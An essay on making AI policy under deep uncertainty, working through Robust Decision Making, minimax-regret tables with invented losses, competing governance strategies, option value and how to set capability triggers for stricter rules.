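Planners usually try to agree on what will happen and then pick the policy that suits it best. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, argues that this can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when experts and decision-makers are both sure to be surprised. In Robust Decision Making, which he and others developed at RAND, analysts instead start with a policy and look for the futures in which it would fail.

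*Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) describes how Groves and Lempert applied the central part of the five-step method to water supply in southern California.

1. Analysts frame the choice. They list the goals, the available policies and the factors nobody can predict, and they build a model of how these affect each other. Groves and Lempert had 24 policies, 16 uncertain factors such as population growth, and a single measure of cost.
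2. They run the policies through many futures. In the water study this meant simulating the years 2000 to 2030 with 500 different combinations of the uncertain factors.
3. They find where the leading policy fails. Groves and Lempert took the policy that looked best on the state's own projections, and counted a failure whenever another policy beat it by more than a set amount. An algorithm then searched for patterns. It found two groups of failures, which it could describe with only three of the 16 factors. In "Rapid Growth" the region had too little water, and in "Soft Landing" it had paid for more than it needed.
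4. They amend the policy to deal with those failures and run it again. In another of Helgeson's examples, the managers of Amsterdam's Schiphol airport worry that the airline KLM will move its main hub to Paris, so they add a plan to attract other carriers.
5. They compare the trade-offs between the policies that remain. The result is often a conditional statement, such as "this policy is better unless demand grows faster than that". A careful team then searches for futures that would overturn its conclusion.

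In the water study, one group of futures reflects an underestimate of demand and the other an overestimate, and AI rules could fail because of the same two errors. The groups are only a rough guide to where the plan fails, because it did acceptably in 39% of the simulated futures inside "Rapid Growth", and a quarter of all the failures fell outside both groups.

AI policy has no simulation as good as the ones water planners use, because nobody can model with much confidence how a law would affect companies, criminals and the pace of research. The series *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, written for AI governance researchers, encourages them to build such models. In the meantime, a small team can follow the same steps with three to five futures and a table of rough scores. The team will probably miss unusual combinations of factors that a computer would find, but it will still have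 to write down where its preferred policy fails.

### Minimax regret

Regret is the gap between what a policy costs in a given future and what the best policy for that future would have cost. Let L(p, f) be the loss from policy p in future f, and let B(f) be the lowest loss that any policy on the list has in that future. Then the regret is

R(p, f) = L(p, f) − B(f)

The minimax-regret rule looks at each policy's largest regret in any future,

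M(p) = the maximum of R(p, f) over all futures f

and picks the policy with the smallest M(p). It doesn't use probabilities.

Suppose a legislature has three options for AI agents. It can require strict licensing now, make no rule until somebody proves harm, or require developers to report what their agents can do, with stricter duties that take effect once agents reach a stated capability. The losses below are invented and combine harm, compliance costs and delayed benefits on a single scale. Regrets are in brackets.

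| Policy | Slow | Steady | Fast | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict licensing now | 30 (30) | 20 (8) | 25 (0) | 30 |
| No rule until harm is proven | 0 (0) | 25 (13) | 100 (75) | 75 |
| Reporting plus a trigger | 5 (5) | 12 (0) | 45 (20) | **20** |

Reporting wins because it is never very far from the best policy, although it is the best only when progress is steady. A more cautious legislature might ignore regret and look only at the worst loss. It would then choose licensing, which never loses more than 30, while reporting can lose 45.

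If agents pass the threshold but the trigger fails, because the test misses it or the regulator is too slow, the loss from reporting under fast progress rises from 45 to 90. Reporting's largest regret is then 65, so licensing is the better choice, with a largest regret of 30. The two rules tie when reporting's loss under fast progress is 55. If the drafters are willing to average over cases where the trigger works and cases where it fails, reporting stays ahead only while the chance of failure is below about 22%.

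The drafters should now amend the policy, for example by adding a backstop that starts the stricter duties after two years unless the regulator finds them unnecessary. Say this raises the losses under slow, steady and fast progress to 12, 16 and 48, but limits the loss to 50 if the trigger fails. The largest regret is then 25, even if the trigger fails, and the amended policy does better than licensing. The legislature would accept a somewhat higher loss under slow progress in order to depend much less on the trigger.

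Someone who assigns slow, steady and fast progress probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 can instead compare the policies by expected loss. Reporting with a working trigger has an expected loss of 0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.2 × 45 = 16.5, compared with 24 for licensing and 32.5 for no rule, so reporting is the best choice under both methods.

Expected loss and the regret rule differ much more about the broken trigger. If the trigger is certain to fail, the expected loss from reporting is 25.5, only slightly worse than licensing. Reporting has the lower expected loss until the chance of failure reaches about 83%, whereas licensing becomes the better choice under the regret rule at 22%. A legislature that relies on expected loss could therefore accept a very unreliable trigger, because it thinks progress is unlikely to be fast enough to need one.

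### Objections to the method

Regret depends on which policies are on the list, so adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose somebody adds a moratorium on new agents, with losses of 60, 40 and 10 under slow, steady and fast progress. Its largest regret is 60, which is too high for it to win. But its low loss under fast progress raises the regret from reporting in that future from 20 to 35, so licensing now wins with a largest regret of 30. Helgeson notes the same effect in water planning, where adding a new plan can cause an adequate one to be judged a failure.

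The choice of futures matters as much. Most of licensing's disadvantages in this example arise when progress is slow. If the legislature had followed the UK health department and dropped the slow future, the largest regret would have been 8 for licensing and 20 for reporting, so licensing would have won easily.

Defenders of the method reply that analysts should run the test with several lists and publish the results. If adding a moratorium to the list changes the winner, the choice was close, and the legislature should know that. This is a good reply, but it doesn't settle which list is right. A drafter can at least leave out policies that no legislature could pass and keep every future that credible experts expect.

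Helgeson raises a related worry that Robust Decision Making, by describing futures in terms of where one favoured policy fails, may make it harder to judge the others fairly. The usual remedy is to repeat the exercise starting from each serious rival. In the licensing example, a team that started from reporting would concentrate on fast progress and broken triggers, while a team that started from licensing would concentrate on slow progress and on whether small companies could afford to comply.

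Another objection is that analysts who refuse to give probabilities end up hiding them. Deciding that a future is plausible enough to include is itself a crude judgement about probability. Counting passes and failures can also introduce weights by accident. The UK set has two slow futures, two steady ones and one fast one. An official who reports that a policy "works in four of the five" has in effect given fast progress a weight of 20%, only because the Government Office for Science wrote one such scenario. Minimax regret at least avoids this mistake, because splitting a future in two doesn't change any policy's largest regret.

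People who reason by expected value go further and say that the regret rule is wrong to ignore likelihood. If there were good evidence that slow progress was 90% likely, steady progress 9% and fast progress 1%, making no rule would have an expected loss of about 3, against 6 for reporting. The regret rule would still choose reporting, because it gives unlikely outcomes as much weight as likely ones. Given such evidence, the people who reason by expected value would be right.

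No such evidence exists for AI, where well-informed forecasters differ by decades. A legislature that settled on 20% for fast progress would be choosing a number that many experts consider far too low or far too high. It can instead ask how likely fast progress would have to be to change the decision. In the example, if the probabilities of slow and steady progress stay in a ratio of three to five, reporting has the lowest expected loss until the probability of fast progress reaches about 42%. Legislators then only need to agree on whether the probability is above or below that threshold, and anyone who rejects reporting has to argue that it is above.

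The best way to combine the two methods seems to be to use regret to find the future in which a policy does worst, then use a range of probabilities to judge how much influence that future should have. Regret is also easy to explain to people who disagree about forecasts. It is less good for making the final choice, because a single entry in the table can decide the result.

Neither method helps if the losses are wrong, and in AI policy they are mostly guesses. If the loss from licensing under slow progress were 19 instead of 30, licensing would have the lowest maximum regret. If all the losses under fast progress were ten times as large, because the harm might include a catastrophe, the maximum regret from reporting would be 200 and licensing would be the better choice by a wide margin. People who disagree about licensing often disagree about how much would be lost by requiring it under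 slow progress, or about how much harm fast progress would do. A table of losses won't resolve that disagreement, but it can keep them from arguing about forecasts when they actually disagree about losses.

### Signs of a sham stress test

The clearest sign of a weak test is that the rule comes out unchanged. Robust Decision Making looks for the conditions under which a policy fails, and almost every policy has some. A ministry that reports good results in every scenario has probably chosen easy scenarios or scored its own rule generously. It should be able to name the scenario in which its rule does worst and say what it changed as a result.

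The alternatives used for comparison also matter. Officials who favour a rule may compare it only with a total ban and complete inaction, which make it seem moderate. A fair comparison includes the option that the rule's most capable critics would choose.

Some tests use futures that are out of date. In December 2026, a "slow" future in which AI never gets beyond four-hour software tasks is already false, so passing a test against it is no evidence that a rule will work. Other tests leave out the possibility that progress will be much slower, or much faster, than expected, usually because the people running them find a stall or a take-off too silly to discuss.

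Assumptions about the rule itself are easier to miss. A test may vary the speed of AI progress but still assume that the regulator has enough staff, companies report honestly and the trigger works. In the example, dropping the last assumption changed regret by 45 points, more than the gap between any two policies' scores under slow progress. A reader should check that the test includes at least one future in which the rule does not operate as planned.

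Finally, officials may publish the winning option without the table. Outsiders then cannot check whether a slightly different guess about a single figure, such as what licensing would cost small firms, would have reversed the result.

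## Deciding what to do now and what to hold back

A stress test shows where a rule would fail, but a government still has to choose which measures to take this year and which to keep in reserve. Writers on AI policy give four main answers. Governments could rely on the market and existing law, restrict AI until someone shows it is safe, regulate ahead of need, or build their capacity to regulate while holding back burdensome rules. Building capacity looks best for most purposes, but it works only if governments are willing to use what they build, and it is poorly suited to irreversible harms.

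### Relying on the market and existing law

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants American policymakers to treat AI as they treated the internet in the 1990s, when they declined to create a federal internet regulator. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* (2025), he gives that restraint much of the credit for a digital economy that by 2022 made up 10% of US GDP and provided 8.9 million jobs. Under this approach, regulators and courts could still use consumer protection, civil rights law, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits to address harm from AI after it occurred.

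He proposes a temporary ban on certain new AI rules. His best argument is that experts could use the time to find out which problems deserve regulation. The ban would also protect small companies, which find compliance hardest. US legislators introduced more than 900 AI bills in the first three months of 2025, compared with 743 in all of 2024.

The precedents he cites make it doubtful that the ban would be temporary. Congress passed a moratorium on certain internet taxes in 1998 and made it permanent in 2016. A similar restriction on rules for commercial human spaceflight began in 2004 and runs until 2028. Both may have been good policy, but a 24-year pause on AI rules would be a bet that existing law can cope however fast AI progresses.

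Ramzanali and Lenhart doubt that existing law can cope with AI even now. AI companies train models on data from the web and data brokers, run them on cloud services, and reach users through search engines and app stores. In their view, the US never dealt with the problems in those older markets, so a government that relies on existing law for AI is relying on law that already has gaps.

Thierer does support some federal oversight of the most advanced models. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), he told Congress that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, should oversee their safety and security, and that Congress could give it more authority and money. He was also open to light federal rules on transparency or liability, and he objects mainly to state regulation.

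### Restricting AI until it is safe

Advocates of precaution think the danger is too great to learn about by experience. An October 2025 statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

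Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* explains why ordinary regulation might not be enough. Developers don't know how to make an AI system reliably care about what people want. They can train a model to refuse to help a bomb-maker, but that doesn't prevent legal, profitable uses such as replacing most of a workforce. Competition also pushes companies and armies to hand AI decisions they no longer understand, because rivals who do so move faster. On this view, people might lose control before the evidence is conclusive.

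*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how a halt might work. The US and China would lead a coalition that limited the scale of AI training and banned dangerous research. The parties don't trust each other, so much of the proposal concerns verification. People could keep using today's safe applications. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this doesn't yet exist.

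Winter and Bullock reply that restrictions in democracies might only leave the research to authoritarian states. That is a good objection to a ban in one country, but a weak one to an agreement that would bind China. Their better reply is that restricting AI could also lead to catastrophe, since powerful AI might prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war. A case for precaution is incomplete if it counts only the disasters that AI could cause.

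How much a country gives up by being cautious also depends on what its government restricts. If progress is slow, it gives up very little by banning only superintelligence, because nobody could have built it anyway. It would give up more by limiting training, since that would also hold back better versions of ordinary products, and most by requiring a licence for every AI system.

In April 2026, Winter and Bullock thought an international ban or a moratorium on data centres had no realistic chance of becoming law soon. Politics may change faster than that suggests. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model because of its hacking ability, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, called for companies to prove models safe before release, as drug makers must. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, called his proposal an overreaction. It did not become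 law, but it came much closer than most people would have predicted a year earlier.

### Regulating ahead of need

Supporters of anticipatory governance think regulators can foresee where a new technology is heading well enough to have rules ready before a disaster shows they are needed. They don't assume that the technology is harmful. Preparing early matters most where harm would arrive faster than a legislature could respond. For instance, nobody in early 2025 knew how quickly AI would improve at hacking, but nearly everyone who made a forecast expected it to improve a lot. A government could have started strengthening hospital and power-grid security on that basis.

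Winter and Bullock object that governments are terrible at predicting technology. They cite the International Energy Agency, which for over a decade forecast that the growth of solar power would level off or reverse, while the industry kept growing by about 25% a year. If anything, this supports acting earlier, since the agency underestimated progress. Their stronger example is the American home-taping law, whose drafters correctly expected digital copying to matter but were wrong about which device people would use.

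Policymakers can often foresee the general direction of a technology more easily than they can choose the right remedy. That favours preparing for a broad kind of harm over writing detailed duties for products that don't exist yet. But it doesn't rule out all early regulation, and Bullock (2026) concedes that someone could reasonably want strict rules now if they were confident that the safety benefits outweighed the drawbacks of slower innovation.

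### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock propose building capacity now and holding off on heavy rules, an approach they call "radical optionality". Their argument depends on four assumptions.

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. They mean AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
2. Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what benefits and risks it will bring, or how best to manage them.
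3. A technology that powerful, with military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Governments take years to build the capacity for such oversight, so they can't wait until the technology exists.

The first assumption is modest because it requires only a possibility. The third is hard to deny if you accept the first. Winter and Bullock point out that almost nobody wants a free market in nuclear weapons, even among people who regret the overregulation of nuclear power.

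The other two assumptions support their case less well. Not knowing what risks AI will bring is no more a reason to hold back regulation than to hold back AI. Winter and Bullock choose between them using the rule of thumb that new technologies have usually benefited society in the long run. People who favour precaution presume the opposite, and this difference explains much of the disagreement. The fourth assumption supports starting immediately, but it also means that the capacity could arrive too late if progress is very fast.

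### What governments would build

The first step is to require companies to share information. A transparency requirement makes a company publish facts about its models so that academics and campaigners can examine them. A reporting requirement makes it send the facts to a government office. Because the reports aren't public, they can include trade secrets and details that would help an attacker. Winter and Bullock want both requirements, with reports going to the federal government because most states can't handle secret material securely. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

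Reporting can take very little work. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have had about five companies each email the government once every few months on matters such as safety test results and how they protected their models from theft. The companies did not object to the basic idea, although OpenAI and Anthropic asked for changes. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

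Companies may report selectively. Winter and Bullock would therefore add audits, in which independent or government auditors check whether a company's plan for managing risks is adequate and whether the company follows it. Audits cost companies more than reporting does, but some leading developers have asked for them.

Employees are another check. California law protects workers who report a breach of the law, but a model can be dangerous even if its developer has broken no law. A newer state law covers disclosures about catastrophic risk, but only by employees whose job is to assess or manage such risks. An engineer who found a danger while doing other work might have no protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, would protect anyone who told the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security,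 much as existing law protects railway workers.

Governments need people who can understand all this information. Winter and Bullock want Congress to establish CAISI in law, with more money and a wider remit. CAISI has signed agreements with frontier companies to test models before release, as Lawfare reports, and it sometimes tests them jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, which gets about ten times as much funding even though most frontier companies are American. Governments could also share test results with allies and make clear that companies may exchange safety information without breaching antitrust law.

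Hiring is probably the hardest part. Private companies can pay some AI researchers many times a government salary, and government recruitment is slow. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the US government could call on in an emergency. In Europe, they would resist political pressure to divide AI posts among the member states' nationalities. They want governments to employ more experts than current rules require, so that they are already in place if a crisis comes.

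They also want better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A government achieves little by asking a company to delay releasing a dangerous model if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy. Agencies could publish security standards and make them a condition of federal contracts. The rest of the plan concerns legal drafting, including definitions that a regulator can update and rules that apply only once a stated condition is met.

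Winter and Bullock disagree with Thierer most sharply about state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered blocking most of these laws for up to ten years, but the Senate removed the proposal by 99 votes to 1. Thierer supports such a pause as a chance to learn. Winter and Bullock think it would reduce policymakers' options, because Congress passes so few laws (27 in 2023) that it would probably neither end the pause nor replace the state laws. They would let Congress override state laws one area at a time, after it has decided on a federal approach to each.

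Expertise is also useful under the other three approaches. Thierer wants CAISI to oversee frontier models. A licensing authority would need people who could judge evidence of safety. In *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* (2026), Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock discuss the danger that European regulators will adopt precautionary rules without the expertise to enforce them. Scher and colleagues' agreement would need inspectors. A well-staffed testing body is therefore about as close as AI policy comes to a measure everyone should want.

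### Option value

The economic case for keeping options open goes back to 1974, when Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as whether to build on wild land. An owner who waits can still build later, but one who builds can't restore the wilderness. Someone who compares only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too often, because that comparison ignores option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

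Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a powerful model so that anyone can run it. Publishing now would bring society 10 units of benefit, and publishing in a year would bring 8. There is a 10% chance that the model will enable attacks that do 60 units of harm.

- If the company publishes now, the expected value is 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 4.
- If it waits a year, finds out whether the model is dangerous and publishes only if it isn't, the expected value is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2.

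Waiting a year is worth 7.2, compared with 4 for publishing now and 0 for never publishing. A planner who considered only the last two options would publish now. The benefit of waiting comes entirely from learning, because if the year revealed nothing, the company would publish anyway and the value would be only 8 − 6 = 2. The option value is therefore 7.2 − 2 = 5.2.

Most of this advantage disappears if the testing is poor. If a year of tests caught only half of the dangerous models, the value of waiting would fall to 0.9 × 8 + 0.05 × (8 − 60) = 4.6, hardly more than the value of publishing immediately. A government that delays a decision without paying anyone to investigate loses the benefits of acting sooner and gets very little in return.

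Winter and Bullock apply this argument to regulation, and advocates of precaution can apply it to AI itself. Neither side can claim that the delay it prefers is harmless, since a patient's death while a useful medicine is delayed is also an irreversible loss.

Whether to act now or hold back depends on which step would be harder to undo, and that varies from case to case. Companies run most leading models on their own servers, where they can change or withdraw them, whereas a bad licensing law is slow and difficult to repeal. It therefore usually makes sense to hold back heavy rules for those models. But nobody can recall every copy of a model's weights once they are published, and Lawfare makes the same point about advanced chips once they have left the country. For open weights, option value favours testing models before publication, even if this slows innovation somewhat.

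### How likely fast progress has to be

A small calculation shows when it pays to build capacity in advance. Suppose it costs 2, whatever happens. If progress is fast, an unprepared government suffers a loss of 100 and a prepared one a loss of 50. If p is the probability of fast progress, the capacity is worth building when

50p > 2

which means when p is above 4%.

Now suppose that officials with new powers tend to use them, and that this adds an expected 3 in needless regulation whenever progress is not fast. The condition becomes

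50p > 2 + 3(1 − p)

and the break-even probability rises to 5/53, or about 9%.

A government may also never exercise the option. Even with the staff, reports and legal powers, it could be too divided or too frightened of industry to act. If it has only an even chance of acting when progress is fast, the expected saving falls from 50 to 25.

| | No needless regulation | Needless regulation costs 3 unless progress is fast |
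|---|---|---|
| **Government acts in time** | 4% | 9% |
| **Even chance that it acts in time** | 8% | 18% |

These numbers are invented, but it is probably true more widely that the price of the capacity matters less than how officials behave once they have it. Even the highest figure is below the probability many serious forecasters would give to fast progress, so the case for building capacity holds under some quite pessimistic assumptions.

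In the April version of their paper, Winter and Bullock want governments to devote "an almost unlimited amount" of money, effort and political capital to optionality. The published version, as quoted by Clark in *Import AI 456*, says "an extraordinary amount" instead. They argue that even if there is a 95% chance the money is wasted, a 5% chance of some positive effect would justify the cost a thousand times over.

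In the example, a 5% chance of fast progress gives an expected saving of 2.5 for a cost of 2. The capacity is therefore worth building, but the saving is only 1.25 times the cost. Including needless regulation raises the expected cost to 4.85, more than the saving, so the government should not build the capacity.

For a 5% chance of success to repay the cost a thousand times, success has to be worth 20,000 times the cost. A billion-dollar programme would need to prevent $20 trillion of damage, roughly a sixth of what the world produces in a year. That isn't absurd for a technology that might cause a catastrophe, but "some positive impact" could be very small. If a billion-dollar programme has a 5% chance of reducing the risk of a $100 trillion disaster, it is worth $50 billion when success would cut the risk by one percentage point, but only $50 million, a twentieth of its cost, when success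 would cut it by a thousandth of a point.

Each further increase in spending also has to be worth its cost. If a second outlay of 2 reduced the loss under fast progress by only another 10, it would be worthwhile only if fast progress were at least 20% likely. Experts and political attention are the scarcest resources, and a government can't simply buy more of them, so a project with a 5% chance of helping may take them from one with a 50% chance.

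Winter and Bullock answer part of this. They limit their claim to measures that seem likely to do more good than harm, and say that governments should be wary of counterproductive ones. That condition makes their argument much more reasonable, but the argument then depends on needless regulation doing almost no harm.

### Overregulation and abuse

Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that it may not be. In June, President Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models, which the Center for American Progress traces to the development of Mythos. The order said that nothing in its testing provisions authorised mandatory licensing. But Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* observes that the same section set up a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability, which a licensing system would need.

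By the end of the month, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the voluntary programme had become licensing in practice. The administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model on security grounds, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small set of US companies at the government's request. Thierer and a colleague had already criticised the Fable decision as an escalation of government intervention, according to the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

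This is evidence for the worry that a government with the tools to intervene will find reasons to use them. But it can also support the opposite conclusion. Lawfare warns that an unprepared government is likely to overreact when a model surprises it, and the calls for drug-style licensing did follow such a surprise. Officials who have tested a model thoroughly might restrict one dangerous feature and leave the rest alone. The 3 in the example could therefore be too high or too low, and a single summer isn't enough to tell which, but setting it at zero would be a mistake.

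Deliberate abuse is a separate danger. Clark, who works at Anthropic and agrees with all of the recommendations, warns that a motivated government can use a modest power far more forcefully than its drafters intended. For this reason, Winter and Bullock leave broader emergency powers out of their plan. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish a domestic company over a contract negotiation.

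The plan's main safeguard is oversight by elected politicians, including the White House. That may restrain an overzealous agency, but it is little help when the pressure comes from the White House. It seems safer to build the parts of the plan that are hard to misuse, such as testing, expert staff and whistleblower protection, before giving officials the power to issue orders to companies.

### Measures for any speed, and measures for one

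The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* sorts measures for Europe by how fast AI would have to improve for them to be needed. The institute, a German nonprofit, gives a 5% probability to a plateau over the next three years, 50% to progress at the recent pace and 45% to acceleration. The paper's full list has 20 "no-regret" measures, which are worth taking at every plausible speed of progress, and 13 that depend on the speed. The August 2026 web edition has the same totals, but the paper's summary gives them as 19 and 12.

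| When Europe would need it | Stated probability | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| At any speed | 100% | AI competence centres in government; mandatory monitoring of AI capabilities; a study of which jobs are most exposed |
| Unless progress stalls | 95% | An early warning system for leaps in capability; defences against cyberattacks by AI agents; faster approval of AI in health care |
| Only if progress accelerates | 45% | Ways to intervene quickly after a sudden leap; plans for severe job losses; emergency sources of tax revenue |

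This is a useful exercise for any government, partly because it covers schools, taxes and jobs as well as safety. Most of the no-regret measures make sense even if AI never improves again. For example, schools need new kinds of assessment because students already use chatbots for their essays.

The institute applies the no-regret label too generously in places, because it scores each measure by impact, probability and urgency but not by cost. Its list includes "moonshots" for new European AI architectures, which a government might well regret if they consumed a large research budget and produced nothing. A measure can be useful at every speed of progress and still be a poor use of money, so a no-regret list needs to include what each measure would cost.

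Governments would also have the least time to build the measures for accelerated progress if they waited until the acceleration was clear. A finance ministry can't design a new tax in the month that payroll revenue collapses. The 45% probability is a reason not to use such measures yet, but it is far above the break-even figures in the earlier example, so it doesn't justify delaying their preparation. Drafting an emergency tax costs little, and the ministry doesn't have to introduce it unless it is needed.

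### Industry support and lost credibility

AI companies have been friendly to much of this agenda, which makes some people suspicious, since a company that expects regulation may like a plan that begins with years of preparation. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Govern AI When You Can't Predict the Future*, a podcast interview with Bullock, has a segment on whether the approach is too convenient for industry. Bullock has answered in writing that companies have an honest reason to support it, because they would rather face a competent regulator than a panicked one if the public suddenly demands regulation.

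That is plausible, and company support doesn't make a policy bad. But a legislature can test that support by asking companies whether they also back the measures that burden them, such as outside audits and protection for employees who go to the government. A company that welcomes more funding for CAISI but lobbies against the audits and protections is probably trying to delay stricter rules.

Voluntary schemes deserve the same scrutiny. In October 2026 the White House and several leading companies published a joint commitment on frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes it as a step towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves questions open. Companies may well write better standards than officials would, but Winter and Bullock object that an industry group has no legal power over a member that defects when billions of dollars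 are at stake.

For now, US politics may limit Congress to modest measures anyway. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that many members of the new Congress want heavier rules, but any bill must survive a veto from a president who favours a light touch. He sees this as a chance to pass light regulation, and it is also a chance to pass most of Winter and Bullock's list.

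Ord warns that people who justify early action by predicting AGI by, say, 2030 can lose credibility if it doesn't arrive. Supporters of capacity-building face less of this risk than supporters of a ban, because they need only claim that fast progress is possible. They can reduce the risk further by choosing measures with some use today. For example, a testing body can examine the models companies already sell, so few people will call it a waste in 2031 even if progress has stalled. A demand for almost unlimited money would damage its supporters' credibility much more in that case.

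### When keeping options open becomes inaction

A minister can claim to be keeping options open while doing nothing, though the inaction is usually visible in the budget. A government that is building capacity can say how many AI specialists it employs, how many posts are vacant and which tests it could not run last year.

Information that changes no decisions is another bad sign. If companies send reports every quarter and nobody can name a test, an inspection or a piece of advice that resulted, the reporting requirement is only producing paperwork. The same problem arises when a testing body publishes its findings but nobody in government has a duty to respond.

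Officials should also be able to say what they are waiting to learn and what they would do if they learned it. Otherwise, they can respond to each new incident by commissioning another study. One test is how long they would need to bring a rule into force if they became convinced tomorrow that they needed one. If it would still take three years, they do not have a useful option to act later, and a rehearsal would probably show what causes the delay.

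While a government gathers evidence, others may close off its options. Developers may publish the weights of highly capable models that nobody has tested, or a legislature may block local rules without replacing them. A government that lets this happen has made its choice by default. If ministers extend a one-year pause on AI rules for the third time while their testing body still has no secure budget, they have in practice adopted Thierer's policy without the oversight he would give CAISI.

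## Setting triggers that bring stricter rules into force

A government that keeps a strict rule in reserve can decide when to use it as events unfold, or it can set the conditions now. A trigger is a condition, stated in advance, that brings a stricter or looser rule into force when it is met. Since 2023, AI companies have used a version called an if-then commitment, a promise to apply specified safeguards if a model reaches a specified capability.

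Triggers appeal to people who disagree about forecasts. Those who expect AI to stall can accept a strict rule because they think it will never apply, and those who expect a take-off get a rule in time to matter. But when a model nears the threshold, whoever has to pay for the safeguards has a reason to argue that the model hasn't crossed it.

### The parts of a trigger

In the earlier licensing example, the best policy was a reporting duty, with stricter duties to follow once agents reached a stated capability. To turn that into a working rule, drafters would have to settle six things:

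1. what to measure (the indicator), such as the length of task that agents can complete
2. the level at which the rule changes
3. who takes the measurement, and how often
4. what follows, in enough detail that a company could start preparing for it
5. who can override the trigger, for how long, and whether they must give reasons in public
6. what switches the stricter rule off again if progress stalls.

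Xavier proposes triggers of this kind for ministries, courts and other public bodies that use AI. If certain capabilities or patterns of incidents emerged, stricter access controls, independent review or even suspension would start automatically. Automatic rules give companies less opportunity to lobby the official in charge. But somebody still has to declare that the condition has been met, and most problems with real triggers have arisen at that step.

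### Choosing what to measure

| Indicator | Speed | Ease of gaming | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | Fast for simple tests, slow for laboratory trials | Fairly easy if the developer runs them | High scores on simple tests don't prove real danger |
| Time horizon | Fairly fast, once an outside group has the model | Harder, if outsiders keep the tasks secret | Individual estimates are imprecise and mostly cover software |
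| Incidents | Slow, because the harm comes first | Companies can fail to report them | Counts also rise with use and press attention |
| AI's share of research work | Early, before the resulting models exist | Easy, because the company holds the data | AI's contribution is hard to separate from extra staff and computing power |

Capability tests are the most common trigger, but they are better for ruling out danger than for establishing it. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing these tests doesn't show that the risk is high, though. The company also supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

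A developer can also unintentionally make a model look weaker than it is. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year of testing and found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step.

Incidents are much harder to dispute than test scores, but waiting for one before tightening the rules gives up most of the benefit of planning ahead, so incident triggers are best used as a backstop in case the other indicators miss something. Xavier treats press reports of incidents as an early sign of what worries the public, but warns that the reports are an incomplete measure of harm.

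AI's share of research work is the indicator closest to the main worry about fast progress, which is that AI will speed up its own development. It is also the hardest for outsiders to check, as the redactions in METR's assessment of Anthropic showed. A regulator could use a quick, rough indicator to start an inquiry, then require better evidence before imposing the most expensive duties.

### How early a trigger has to fire

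A trigger set at the point of danger fires too late, because safeguards take time to build. The response lag is the time between noticing the need for a rule and having it work in practice. Suppose that agents become dangerous, without new safeguards, at a time horizon of D hours, and that the horizon doubles every d months. If the trigger fires at T hours and the safeguards take L months to work, the horizon will by then have grown to T × 2^(L/d). The safeguards arrive in time only if that is no higher than D, so the highest safe trigger level is

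T = D / 2^(L/d)

This example assumes a danger level of 160 hours, or four weeks of full-time work, and a lag of 12 months. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold during the lag, so the trigger should be about 16 hours. If it doubles every seven months, it will grow about 3.3-fold, so the trigger should be about 49 hours.

Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours, which is past the first level but short of the second. At the faster pace, the models would reach 160 hours in about nine months, so safeguards that took a year would be about three months late. At the slower pace, the models would take 18 months, and the same safeguards would be ready six months early.

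A drafter who is unsure of the pace can compare the consequences of setting the trigger too low and too high. If the true doubling time is seven months, a 16-hour trigger brings the rule into force about 11 months too early. If it is 3.6 months, a 49-hour trigger leaves people without the safeguards for about six months after the danger arrives. Unless the rule is very expensive, the lower trigger seems better.

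| Response lag | Trigger level if capability doubles every 3.6 months | Trigger level if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90 hours | 119 hours |
| 12 months | 16 hours | 49 hours |
| 24 months | 1.6 hours | 15 hours |

Cutting the lag from 12 months to three moves the faster-pace trigger from 16 hours to 90 hours. That is a bigger change than settling the dispute about the doubling time would make. A government also has far more control over its own delays than over forecasts, and can shorten them by drafting the rule, hiring the inspectors and rehearsing the announcement before the trigger is reached. Measures that need two years, such as a new inspectorate, shouldn't wait for a trigger, because today's models have already passed the level at which it would have to be set under either pace.

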